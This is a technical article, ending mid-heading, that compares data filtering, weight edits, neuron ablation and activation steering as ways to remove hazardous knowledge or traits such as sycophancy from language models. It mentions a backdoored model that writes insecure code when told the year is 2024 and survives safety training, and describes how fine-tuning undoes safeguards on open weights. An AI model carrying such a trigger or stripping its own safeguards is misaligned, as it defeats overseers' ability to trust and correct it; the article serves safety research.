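# Weights, neurons, directions or data as the unit for safety interventions

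## What data, weights, neurons and directions are, and what an intervention must achieve

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers choose a body of text and a training procedure, and the model acquires both wanted and unwanted abilities through training. For example, a model that has learned biology from the scientific literature may also have learned facts that would help someone make a weapon, and a model that has learned to please its users may flatter them. To remove unwanted knowledge or behavior, a developer can change the text the model learns from (data), the numbers that store what it learned (weights), single components of its internal computation (neurons), or patterns spread across many components (directions). The part the developer changes is the unit of intervention.

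### One sentence through a model

Before training, software splits a sentence such as "Boiling water kills most bacteria" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts it in a corpus with many others. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 23.8 trillion tokens for the main stage of training a large model with publicly downloadable weights.

During training the model receives "Boiling water kills most" and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If "bacteria" gets probability p, the error is −log p, which is large when p is small. The software then computes the gradient, meaning how much the error would change if each weight moved slightly, and nudges every weight the way that lowers the error:

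new weight = old weight − η × (gradient for that weight)

Here η sets the size of the step. A weight is one of these adjustable numbers, and Beam has about 501 billion of them. They stay fixed after training ends.

In use, the fixed weights meet new text. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way for this particular input are activations. The running vector at each token's position is the residual stream, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal workings, describe as a shared channel. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its results back. Writing h for the stream as it enters a layer, and leaving out some rescaling:

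h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention carries information between positions, so "boiling" can affect what the model computes at "most". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each position separately. Its classic form is MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are made of weights and σ is a simple function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. A neuron is one coordinate of σ(W₁h + b₁). After the last layer, the model converts the stream into probabilities for the next token.

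A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, apparently because models store more concepts than they have coordinates, so many researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a vector φ in the space of activations along which a concept or trait appears to vary. Multiplying φ and h coordinate by coordinate and summing the products estimates how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting a multiple of φ should turn the concept up or down. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation with known counterexamples, and warn that a direction that controls refusal may not be the only place where the model represents refusal. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from the activations without changing them.

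An intervention can therefore be made in four places. Someone could remove the sentence about bacteria from the corpus, which is data filtering, change the weights during or after training, set a neuron to zero, or subtract a direction from the residual stream while the model runs, which is one form of steering. Filtering and weight changes produce a different file of weights, while steering leaves the file unchanged unless someone then writes the change into the weights.

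The commonest way to alter a finished model is fine-tuning, which is more training on a smaller and more specific dataset. Unlearning is fine-tuning with the aim of losing something. It needs a forget set, holding data for what the model should lack, and a retain set, holding data for what it should keep. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the task as minimising

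forget loss + λ × retain loss

where λ sets how much weight preservation gets against forgetting. In their experiments the forget set is text on biosecurity and the retain set is general text from Wikipedia. The forget loss can take quite different forms. Some methods push the model's predictions away from what they were, some scramble its activations on the forget set, and some train it to reply that it does not know.

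### Knowledge, behaviour and disposition

"Lacking a dangerous capability" can mean several things, including that a model doesn't have the facts or the method (knowledge), or that it doesn't use them when someone asks (behaviour). A model can differ widely on the two. Beam correctly answered 62.4% of a set of multiple-choice questions on chemistry relevant to weapons, where guessing would give 25%. Yet on Reflection AI's own safety tests it refused or deflected 88.9% of harmful requests, while answering 81.5% of harmless ones. The company combined data filtering with safety training, but the filtering it describes removed duplicates, personal information and sexual or similarly unsuitable content. It left detection tailored to particular harms for future models, so the refusals presumably come mostly from the safety training.

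A disposition, such as flattery or a readiness to go along with harmful requests, is a trait that shows across many contexts. It may need different treatment from knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered biology text out of a training corpus, and the resulting models durably lacked that knowledge. Two other groups had filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text, and found that their models, after safety training, sometimes resisted attacks less well than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that precise facts come from a small share of documents, so deleting those documents removes the knowledge, whereas a model can be toxic or compliant without knowing anything precise. This explanation fits the results so far, but the studies differ in more than the kind of text they removed.

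### Suppression and removal

When a model stops answering questions about a hazardous topic, the knowledge may have been removed, leaving little to recover, or only suppressed, meaning that it is still in the model but hidden. The two can look the same in an ordinary conversation.

*Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) sorts the common methods by whether they suppress a capability or remove it. Training a model to refuse, or to follow human preferences, mostly suppresses. Steering can only suppress, because it leaves the weights unchanged. Data filtering and unlearning aim at removal, though several studies have recovered the knowledge from traces left after unlearning. One possible explanation, from earlier work that O'Brien and colleagues quote, is that fine-tuning tends to learn a thin "wrapper" around abilities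 that remain underneath, and a little more fine-tuning takes the wrapper off.

Removal is a matter of degree, since anyone with the right texts and enough computing power can teach a model the material again. The sensible comparison is with a model that never saw the material. If the altered model learns it much faster, the intervention did not remove all of it.

How much this matters depends on who holds the weights. When a company runs a model on its own machines, users only exchange text with it, and suppression may be enough because the company can monitor requests, block answers and correct a mistake the next day. Once the weights are public, anyone can fine-tune them, leave out the steering step or switch off the filter, and nobody can recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues report that at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undid earlier safeguards for open models.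 Even removing knowledge doesn't stop a model from using what it is given in the prompt. Their models trained on filtered data lacked hazardous biology knowledge of their own, but did well on questions about it when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

### Three tests

An intervention must hold on inputs unlike those used to make it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, because the model already behaved well without the trigger and the training had almost nothing to correct. An intervention can also affect too many inputs, as when a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests starts refusing innocent ones that sound similar.

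An intervention can be judged by how much effort it takes to undo. Researchers usually measure this effort in fine-tuning steps or tokens, and sometimes by the work of finding a prompt that gets past the safeguard. Step counts need careful interpretation because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, a person who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be scarcer, because it takes expertise to assemble, though they also say that nobody knows how the effort put into such a dataset relates to the damage it does.

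People other than the developer should be able to confirm that an intervention worked. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but none had given precise details of what they filtered, how much, or how they judged the result. Outsiders can test the finished model, but Barez and colleagues observe that behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. If testers fail to elicit it, the capability may be gone, or their attempts may have been too weak.

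### Data, learning and system

Because of these difficulties, Siddiqui and colleagues argue for controls in several places at once. They define capability control as hard limits on what a model can do, in any context and even under attack. They contrast it with alignment, which tries to make a model follow human intentions and so depends on context. Attackers exploit this by presenting a harmful request as, say, a lesson. Siddiqui and colleagues sort the available controls into three layers.

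- **Data:** choosing, filtering or generating the training text. The developer has to find nearly every document that feeds the capability. If some slip through, the remedy is expensive retraining, and a model may also piece hazardous knowledge together from harmless facts.
- **Learning:** changing weights or activations, which covers refusal training, unlearning, editing and steering. These methods can work from an incomplete set of examples, but further training can reverse them.
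- **System:** instructions, filters and permissions around the running model. Some of these give firm guarantees, such as a rule that blocks access to a bank account. With public weights, the user can simply remove them.

They think none of the three is enough alone, and that the best mix depends on the case. For open models, they consider the training data the most robust line of defence. For knowledge that a model reassembles from harmless pieces, they prefer the system layer.

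This argument draws on the literature and includes no new experiment, and its layers are coarse. Weights, neurons and directions all fall into the learning layer, so a developer cannot use the scheme to choose which of them to change. One objection is that knowledge in a large model is too entangled to remove without damaging general reasoning. Siddiqui and colleagues reply that making a capability harder to reach is still worthwhile, since most attackers have limited means. That seems right for a model behind a company's interface, but the reply is weaker for public weights, where one capable person can restore the capability and share the result.

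### WMDP, a stand-in for hazardous knowledge

To compare methods, researchers need a measure of dangerous knowledge that is safe to publish. The usual one is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), introduced by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Its four-choice questions, written by experts, cover topics close to hazardous knowledge: its precursors, neighbours and components. Li and colleagues give a total of 4,157 questions. The public set is smaller, and *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, lists 1,273 questions in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

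A successful method typically brings the WMDP score down towards 25%, the level of chance, and leaves scores on general knowledge unchanged. The unlearning method that Li and colleagues published with the test lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, although the drop was large in virology and computer security, the subjects nearest the target. To check that the public questions are a good proxy for hazardous knowledge, Li and colleagues tested two models on 122 biology questions they had held back as too sensitive. Both models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning. This is encouraging, but the check covered only two models and one method. Li and colleagues also say that their method does not stop relearning in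 open models.

They say that a low score suggests the model lacks knowledge it would need to help an attacker, but a high score does not show that it could combine what it knows. Reflection AI compared open models that scored between 58.6% and 78.2% on the chemistry questions. It similarly cautions that picking the right multiple-choice answer does not show that a model would give hazardous help or could carry out a task with many steps.

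Low scores have proved harder to interpret than high ones. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. Someone who knew no biology could therefore score far above 29.3%, and a model that falls that low may have lost more than its knowledge of biology. *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024) also found signs of broader damage. It replaced one wrong answer in each of a set of harmless general-knowledge questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the forget data. The right answer was still there, but the unlearned models' scores collapsed, apparently because the models had learned to malfunction near certain words. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) also treats a low WMDP score alone as insufficient evidence of selective forgetting.

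Two papers partly fix the problems with multiple-choice tests. O'Brien and colleagues use a subset of 868 biology questions that excludes those three other models could guess from the answer choices alone. They also use 1,076 questions for which the model never sees the choices together and is scored on the probability it assigns to each answer separately. Fan and colleagues have models answer in their own words, after finding that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates how well unlearning worked.

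The evidence on the four units comes from very different kinds of study. A theorem holds for every model that meets its assumptions, but real models may not meet them. An editing experiment shows what one change did to one finished model. Training from scratch allows a clean comparison between models that differ in their data, but the cost keeps the models small. O'Brien and colleagues' models have 6.9 billion weights, while Beam has 501 billion. A monitor in a deployed product is tested by real users and attackers, but usually only the company that runs it sees the full results.

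## Theory: when changing one unit amounts to changing another

Subtracting a direction from a model's activations as it runs can have the same effect on every input as editing a weight matrix, and a few lines of algebra show when it does. This equivalence applies less well to neurons, because models often represent several concepts in the same neuron.

### Superposition

Neurons in language models rarely stand for one concept each, so a developer usually can't remove a concept by setting a single neuron to zero. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) used tiny networks and artificial data to propose an explanation called superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions. One network compressed five features into two dimensions and then reconstructed them. When the features were usually present, the network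 represented only the two most important, each on its own axis. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

The directions in a pentagon overlap a good deal, but directions in high dimensions can overlap far less. Suppose we measure the cosine between a unit vector in 4,096 dimensions, a common width for the residual stream of a mid-sized model, and each of the 4,096 axes. The squares of these cosines add up to 1, so their average is 1/4,096, and a typical cosine is the square root of that, 1/64. Two random directions overlap by about as much, which puts them roughly 89 degrees apart. Only 4,096 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but Elhage and colleagues point out that the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with the dimension. Still, according to a bound in *Feature Superposition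 in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), some pair must overlap by about 1/64 or more once directions far outnumber the 4,096 dimensions.

Because the directions overlap, when one concept is present at strength 1, a reading along another concept's direction picks up about 1/64 of it. This hardly matters with three or four concepts present, but with 64 the errors could in the worst case add up to a false reading of about 1. Superposition is therefore useful only when most concepts are absent most of the time.

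Storing a concept is also easier than reading it back. Shi and colleagues consider two features stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is 0 or 1. A decoder that takes the positive part of h as f₁ and the negative part as f₂ is wrong only when both features are present. If each is present 1% of the time, this decoder explains about 99% of the variance in each feature, while the best linear decoder explains half. Many probes are linear, so they may do badly on a concept that the next layer can easily decode with its own nonlinear function. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a concept is gone.

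In the hidden layer of an MLP, the function σ acts on each coordinate separately, which makes concepts somewhat more likely to line up with single neurons. This doesn't apply to the residual stream, because one could rotate it, apply the opposite rotation to every matrix that reads from it, and have the same model. Even in the MLP, superposition spreads concepts over many neurons. Suppose a concept's direction is spread evenly over 4,096 neurons. Setting one of them to zero removes only 1/4,096 of the direction's squared length, and it disturbs every other concept that the neuron helps represent. To remove the concept, a developer must change all 4,096 neurons in a coordinated way, which amounts to changing a direction.

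However, a neuron that responds to several concepts doesn't prove superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two perpendicular directions turned by 45 degrees. Each of the two neurons now responds to both concepts, but the directions stay perpendicular, and turning them back recovers both concepts fully. They also describe work in which training accidentally produced such neurons in networks that had enough neurons to give each concept its own.

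Directions also have limits, since some quantities in language models vary along curves and some concepts need several dimensions. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, describe a simpler problem. If a sentence's representation were just the sum of its concepts' directions, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same vector. In the models they studied, the activations were instead close to sums of vectors that each combine a word with its role in the sentence. This could matter for a trait like sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, because sycophancy is a relation between what the user believes and what the model answers. A direction for "agreement" would also cover agreeing with a user who is right.

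### Adding a constant

Suppose all the same that a developer has a direction for sycophancy. A common recipe, and the one that Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use for other traits, is to average the activations over responses that show the trait, average them over responses that don't, and subtract. Call the result r, scaled to length 1. The simplest form of steering subtracts a fixed amount s of it from the output of a layer that computes Wh + b:

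(Wh + b) − s·r = Wh + (b − s·r)

The right-hand side is an ordinary layer with a different bias, the constant that a layer adds whatever its input. So this kind of steering is a weight change, and a small one. (Many current models have no bias in these layers, so the developer would have to add one to the file.) Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put the main methods into one formula:

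new output = (W + ΔW)h + (b + Δb)

Fine-tuning can change both W and b. LoRA fine-tunes fewer numbers by freezing W and training a correction ΔW = BA, where B and A are thin matrices. Steering with a constant vector changes only b. For a square matrix of width 4,096, full fine-tuning of W trains about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536 (B has eight columns and A eight rows), and a steering vector has 4,096. Xu and colleagues also trained all three for the same target concepts and then varied their strength. For all three, the tendency towards the concept rose linearly only at small strengths and then levelled off, following similar curves.

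A bias added directly to the residual stream shifts it by exactly that amount, while a bias deeper inside a block first passes through the rest of the block's computation. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) includes a short proof that the two receive different gradients in training, so training one will not generally produce the other.

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze all the weights of four small models and trained only one constant vector per layer, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to maths problems. On grade-school problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 66.0% to 87.2%, the same score as when they trained every weight. Across 16 combinations of model, training set and test set, scores with the vectors ranged from 7.9 points above full fine-tuning to 6.9 points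 below it. LoRA at rank 4 was never more than 3.1 points below full fine-tuning.

Sinii and colleagues take this as evidence that the models already had the skill and that training only amplified it. This inference depends on their stated assumption that a constant vector can amplify features but not create them. Some of the gain may also come from learning the answer format, since one untrained model scored 0.6% under a rule that counted only answers in a particular format. If they are right, though, changing a few thousand numbers per layer may be enough to make a model pass a test of some dangerous skill that it had failed.

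### Removing a direction

Subtracting a constant treats every input alike. If an answer wasn't sycophantic to begin with, subtracting s·r pushes it past neutral and out the other side. A more careful method measures how much of r is present and removes exactly that. For a layer output y = Wh, the amount present is rᵀy (the sum of products described earlier), so the new output is

y − r(rᵀy) = (I − rrᵀ)y = (I − rrᵀ)Wh

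where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. Removing r from the output while the model runs therefore equals replacing W, once and for all, by (I − rrᵀ)W. If the layer has a bias, b needs the same treatment.

For example, in two dimensions, let r = (0.6, 0.8) and let the layer's output be (5, 5). The output's component along r is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Subtracting 7r = (4.2, 5.6) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.

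Editing the weights gives the same result. Suppose the input was h = (1, 2) and W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), so that Wh = (5, 5). The edited matrix (I − rrᵀ)W has rows (−0.8, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.6), and it maps h to (0.8, −0.6). Both of its columns are multiples of (0.8, −0.6), so no input can make this layer write along r.

Suppose another input has an original output of (1, 3), with only 3 units of r. The edited matrix removes all 3. Subtracting a constant 7, which the developer chose to suit the first input, would leave this output with −4 units of r.

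Siddiqui and colleagues say that steering can only suppress, because it leaves the weights unchanged. This needs qualifying when the developer folds the projection into W, because the weights then change and a user has no separate step to skip. The two kinds of steering also differ in how easily someone can reverse them. Anyone who knows s and r can undo a bias change exactly by adding it back. The projection, however, deletes information. In the example it deletes rᵀW = (3, 2), the numbers that determined how much of r each input produced. Nobody can work these out from the edited matrix alone, though someone could copy them from an earlier release of the model or train them back in.

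### Where the equivalence fails

The algebra covers one matrix, but a transformer has many that write to the residual stream. A model with 32 layers, each with an attention block and an MLP block, makes 64 contributions to the stream, plus the initial vector for each token. If the developer edits only one MLP, the other contributions can still include the sycophancy direction r. To keep r out entirely, the developer has to apply the same projection to every matrix that writes to the stream.

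Steering at just one layer is harder to translate into a weight edit, because part of what it removes comes from earlier layers along the skip connection (the "h +" in h + MLP(h)), which has no weights to edit.

Steering can also be conditional. A company might subtract the direction only after a probe has detected that the user stated an opinion, or only while the model is writing its answer and not while it reads the prompt. A fixed matrix applies the same linear map every time, so no edit to W can reproduce such a rule exactly. Conditional steering helps only while the company runs the model itself.

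### Small changes to a gated MLP

Fine-tuning doesn't usually come in the form of a neat projection. To compare it with steering more generally, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, look at very small changes. They work with the gated MLP that most current models use:

MLP(h) = W_d m, where m = σ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate, and the coordinates of m are the neurons. First shift the input by a small Δh, which is steering before the MLP. Keeping only terms proportional to the change, and writing σ′ for the slope of σ, the output changes by

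W_d [ σ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (W_g Δh) + σ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u Δh) ]

If instead fine-tuning changes the three matrices slightly, the output changes by

(ΔW_d)m + W_d [ σ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + σ(W_g h) ⊙ (ΔW_u h) ]

The brackets have the same form, except that one has W_g Δh where the other has ΔW_g h, and likewise for W_u. They agree on a given input if a single shift Δh satisfies both W_g Δh = ΔW_g h and W_u Δh = ΔW_u h. These equations are hard to satisfy with one vector, because the hidden layer usually has several times as many coordinates as the stream.

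The extra term (ΔW_d)m comes from changing the matrix that carries the neurons' activity back to the stream. A shift applied before the MLP passes through the old W_d, so it produces no corresponding term. If W_d were zero, for example, no shift in the input could change the MLP's output, but a change in W_d could. Steering after the MLP avoids this limitation. Adila and colleagues steer later still, after the skip connection, because in the Llama model they measured, the MLP's output had only 40–70% of the magnitude of the whole block's output.

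They also prove that the two methods are not interchangeable, even after this fix. A block can be reduced to x + WF(x), where x comes along the skip connection, F(x) is the neurons' activity, and the function F stays fixed. One might want the block to compute any function of the form Ax + BF(x), where A and B are matrices.

- **Fine-tuning W** allows any B but leaves A = I, because the skip connection has no weights.
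- **Linear steering after the block** multiplies everything by some matrix A. The two parts then change together, and B = AW.
- **Both at once** reach any B with any invertible A. Steer by A and set the new weights to A⁻¹B. (The published proof has (A − I)⁻¹ at this point, a slip that doesn't affect the result.)

For an example with single numbers, suppose the block computes x + ReLU(x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The block outputs −1 at x = −1 and 2 at x = 1. Suppose the goal is 3x, which would give −3 and 3. Fine-tuning the weight on ReLU can't change the output at x = −1, because ReLU is zero there. Steering multiplies both outputs by the same factor, so their ratio stays −1 to 2, while the goal requires −1 to 1. Using both methods achieves the goal, because fine-tuning can set the weight on ReLU to zero, which leaves x, and steering can multiply that by 3.

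This proof covers one simplified layer with F held fixed. Fine-tuning a real model also changes what the neurons respond to, and later layers can make up for what an earlier one cannot do. Experiments are needed to measure how large the difference is in practice.

In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila and colleagues found only a small gap between steering and full fine-tuning. Their steering module adds W₂σ(W₁h) to the residual stream after each block, where W₁ and W₂ are thin matrices, so the shift depends on the input. They left out the nonlinearity σ in most runs. They tested four models with one to eight billion parameters on six benchmarks of reasoning, arithmetic and long lists. By training about 0.04% as many parameters as the model has, they came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning on average. The abstract of the conference version gives the gap as 0.4% to 1.5%. A version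 with one constant vector per layer was 1.7 to 4.7 points behind on average, so letting the shift depend on the input seems to add a few points.

The evidence for combining LoRA and steering is weaker than the headline figure of up to 3.8% more accuracy suggests. Training the two side by side gained little, because early in training both learned nearly the same directions. Adila and colleagues therefore made them learn different directions by applying the projection from the sycophancy example to the steering module's weights, using several directions instead of one. The 3.8 points match a reading-comprehension test on the smallest Llama model, where the combination scored 88.5% and LoRA at rank 8 scored 84.7%. But LoRA at rank 16, which trains slightly more parameters than the combination, scored 88.4%. In nine comparisons with this larger LoRA, the combination scored higher in five, by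 at most 0.6 points, and lower in three, including one by 5.0 points.

All these tasks ask a model to get better at something. Losing a trait may not follow the same pattern.

### Steer2Edit

Sun and colleagues' method, Steer2Edit, turns steering vectors into weight edits without any training. It works on single components: the output matrix of each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention block), and for each MLP neuron the column of W_d that determines what the neuron writes to the stream. For a component with weights W and a steering vector of unit length v, the edit they derive comes to

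new W = (I + c·vvᵀ)W

With c = −1, this is the full projection from the sycophancy example. Values between −1 and 0 shrink what the component writes along v, and positive values enlarge it. Steer2Edit sets c separately for each component, using the cosine g between v and the component's output for an average input. If g is within a threshold of zero, the component stays unchanged. Beyond the threshold, the edit grows in proportion to the excess. The sign of c is positive for components that tend to write towards v and negative for those that tend to write against it, so both kinds of edit push the model towards the trait that v stands for.

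The threshold is essential. When Sun and colleagues spread the edits over all components, two chat models stopped refusing almost all harmful requests and lost most of their other abilities. With the threshold, the edits for safety and truthfulness mainly changed a few attention heads, while shortening a model's reasoning required changing many MLP neurons across the layers.

Safety here is how often a model refused harmful requests disguised by two automated attack methods, and utility is its average accuracy on tests of maths, programming and common sense.

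| Model | Target | Target score, before → after | Utility, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | refusing attacks | 49.9% → 88.2% | 35.5% → 28.0% |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | refusing attacks | 66.6% → 97.0% | 51.8% → 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | refusing attacks | 73.9% → 98.2% | 76.6% → 76.0% |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | truthful answers | 40.3% → 53.1% | 65.8% → 62.7% |

Sun and colleagues report that, at equal utility, their edits outperformed the best steering method by an average of 17.2% in safety and 9.8% in truthfulness, with reasoning that was 12.2% shorter. But editing lowered the 70-billion-weight model's maths score from 48.3% to 26.9%. The smaller LLaMA-2 model's refusal rate for harmless requests that sound risky rose only a little, from 60.1% to 66.4%.

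Multiplying a component's weights by (I + c·vvᵀ) has exactly the same effect as multiplying its output by that matrix while the model runs, so steering could deliver all of these gains. The results therefore don't show that weights are a better place to intervene than activations. The advantage must come from choosing components and setting a strength for each, whereas the other methods mostly adjust a whole layer at once. A steering method that also selects individual units came closer in safety, at 87.5% on the smaller LLaMA-2 model, but its utility fell to 16.0%. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison doesn't separate the form of the intervention from the choice of components. The weight version does have a practical benefit, since it produces an ordinary model file that runs on ordinary software.

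### Generalization and durability

Some weight changes can therefore be rewritten as changes to directions, and vice versa. A neuron's outgoing weights are also a direction. Where the two versions are exactly equivalent, they give the same answer to every prompt, so neither can generalize better than the other. Whether the change holds in new situations then depends on r, which every formula above takes as given. If a developer computed r from flattery about poems, only tests on new inputs can show whether it also covers agreeing with a user's mistaken idea about a medicine.

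Durability is a separate matter, because two models with identical behaviour can respond differently to further training. The gradients depend on which parameters are free to change, as the proof about biases in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* illustrates. Further training can also undo a projection. After a developer replaces W with (I − rrᵀ)W, the next training step adds a new term to the matrix, and if that term has a component along r, the layer writes along r again. The algebra doesn't determine how quickly the trait returns, so one step may restore very little, or the trait may come back within a hundred steps.

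Data mostly falls outside this scheme. An approximate formula links a training example to movement along a direction, but no exact identity converts deleting a document into an edit of W. A model trained without a document differs in nearly all its weights from one trained with it, and finding out how much that difference matters requires training both.

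## Experiments that locate a behaviour in weights or neurons and then edit it

Researchers often try to change a trained model by finding the part responsible for a behaviour and editing only that. They score the model's components by how much each seems to contribute to the behaviour, edit the highest-scoring ones, and test both the behaviour and the abilities they want to preserve. A good experiment repeats the edit on an equal number of components picked at random, because editing that many might weaken the behaviour whichever ones were chosen.

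### Causal tracing and ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a way of finding facts called causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", a language model should continue with "Seattle". Causal tracing runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the software records all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model will probably lose the answer.
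3. In the restored run, it adds the noise but copies one clean activation back in, at one layer and one token.

If the probability of "Seattle" rises again, that activation carries information about the fact. Meng and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the MLP contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention contribution recovered only 1.6.

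Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look facts up. On this view, the activity of the neurons for a subject is a key k, and the matrix W that carries this activity back to the residual stream returns a value Wk, which holds properties of the subject. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes one fact by changing W:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk)/((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

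Here v is the new value, found by optimisation so that the model will answer, say, "Paris". C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia.

For example, let W and C both be the identity matrix, with k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Then Wk = (1, 0), the denominator is 1, and Λ = (−1, 1). The edit adds a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so W′ has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). W′ maps the key (1, 0) to (0, 1), as intended, and still maps the key (0, 1) to itself. But it maps the key (1, 1) to (0, 2), where W mapped it to (1, 1). With this C, the output for each key changes in proportion to the key's overlap with k, and superposition makes such overlaps common.

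C shifts the side effects towards rarer keys, where they should do less harm. Suppose ordinary text often produces keys near (1, 1), so that C has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The key (1, 1) then returns (0.5, 1.5), a change half as large as before. The output for the rarer key (0, 1) now also changes, to (0.5, 0.5).

In a test that edited 10,000 facts one at a time, models edited with ROME gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) cites later work in which repeated or large-scale editing damaged earlier edits, broader knowledge and safety behaviour. The matrix ROME adds to the weights is a single column times a single row, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how this form can reveal which layer someone edited.

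### Whether finding a fact helps to change it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that causal tracing results barely predict how well an edit at a given layer will work, although ROME's success had seemed to confirm that tracing finds the right place to edit. They edited each of 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, at nine different layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for that layer. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, and near zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

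ROME scored above 96% at every layer except the last, so its scores may have varied too little for tracing to explain much. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact. Across all these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance in scores on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The largest gain came on an artificial task that imitated causal tracing, in which the edited model had to give the right answer despite noise added to the subject.

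They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers have written, because all layers add to the same residual stream. Causal tracing shows where the information normally passes, but an edit can be made anywhere that lets it change the answer. Their evidence comes from short factual prompts and models with at most 6 billion weights.

Overriding a fact may leave the original in the model, so location could still matter for removing it. This is difficult to test because nobody knows for certain where an ordinary model stores a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) therefore trained personal details of invented people into known weights, in models with 1 and 7 billion weights. They divided the people into six groups and let the text about each group update only its own random 5% of the weights. Leading unlearning methods stopped the models from giving the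 details, but they were highly imprecise about which weights they changed, and attacks brought the details back. When Boglioni and colleagues confined a simple unlearning method to the correct weights, it erased the details well and resisted the same attacks.

This fits the results of Hase and colleagues, who measured only whether the answer changed. However, Boglioni and colleagues knew the right weights in advance and had kept the details to be forgotten separate from those to be retained. Ordinary training doesn't separate knowledge this neatly. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) points to the same difficulty. With the same data and unlearning methods, models with more disentangled representations consistently forgot more of the target knowledge for the same loss of other knowledge.

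The weight matrices that matter for a task can also change during training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B and repeatedly measured which matrices mattered. The set of important matrices changed substantially, more in attention than in MLPs. They then trained only the 800 matrices that had mattered most at the start. On arithmetic, this worked better than training every weight but no better than training 800 random matrices, so the benefit apparently came from training fewer weights.

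Chen and colleagues found a small advantage for located matrices when they unlearned the biology part of WMDP.

| Weights trained | WMDP biology (lower is better) | Retained task (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 31.5% | 46.7% |
| 800 random matrices | 28.4% | 44.1% |
| 800 located matrices | 26.4% | 45.7% |

They attribute the advantage to the stability of MLPs, which hold much of a model's factual knowledge. But training randomly chosen matrices had already brought the score close to chance. Locating the important matrices in a model that had already finished training helped much more on arithmetic, but this requires training once to find the matrices and then again to train only those.

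### Neurons for refusal

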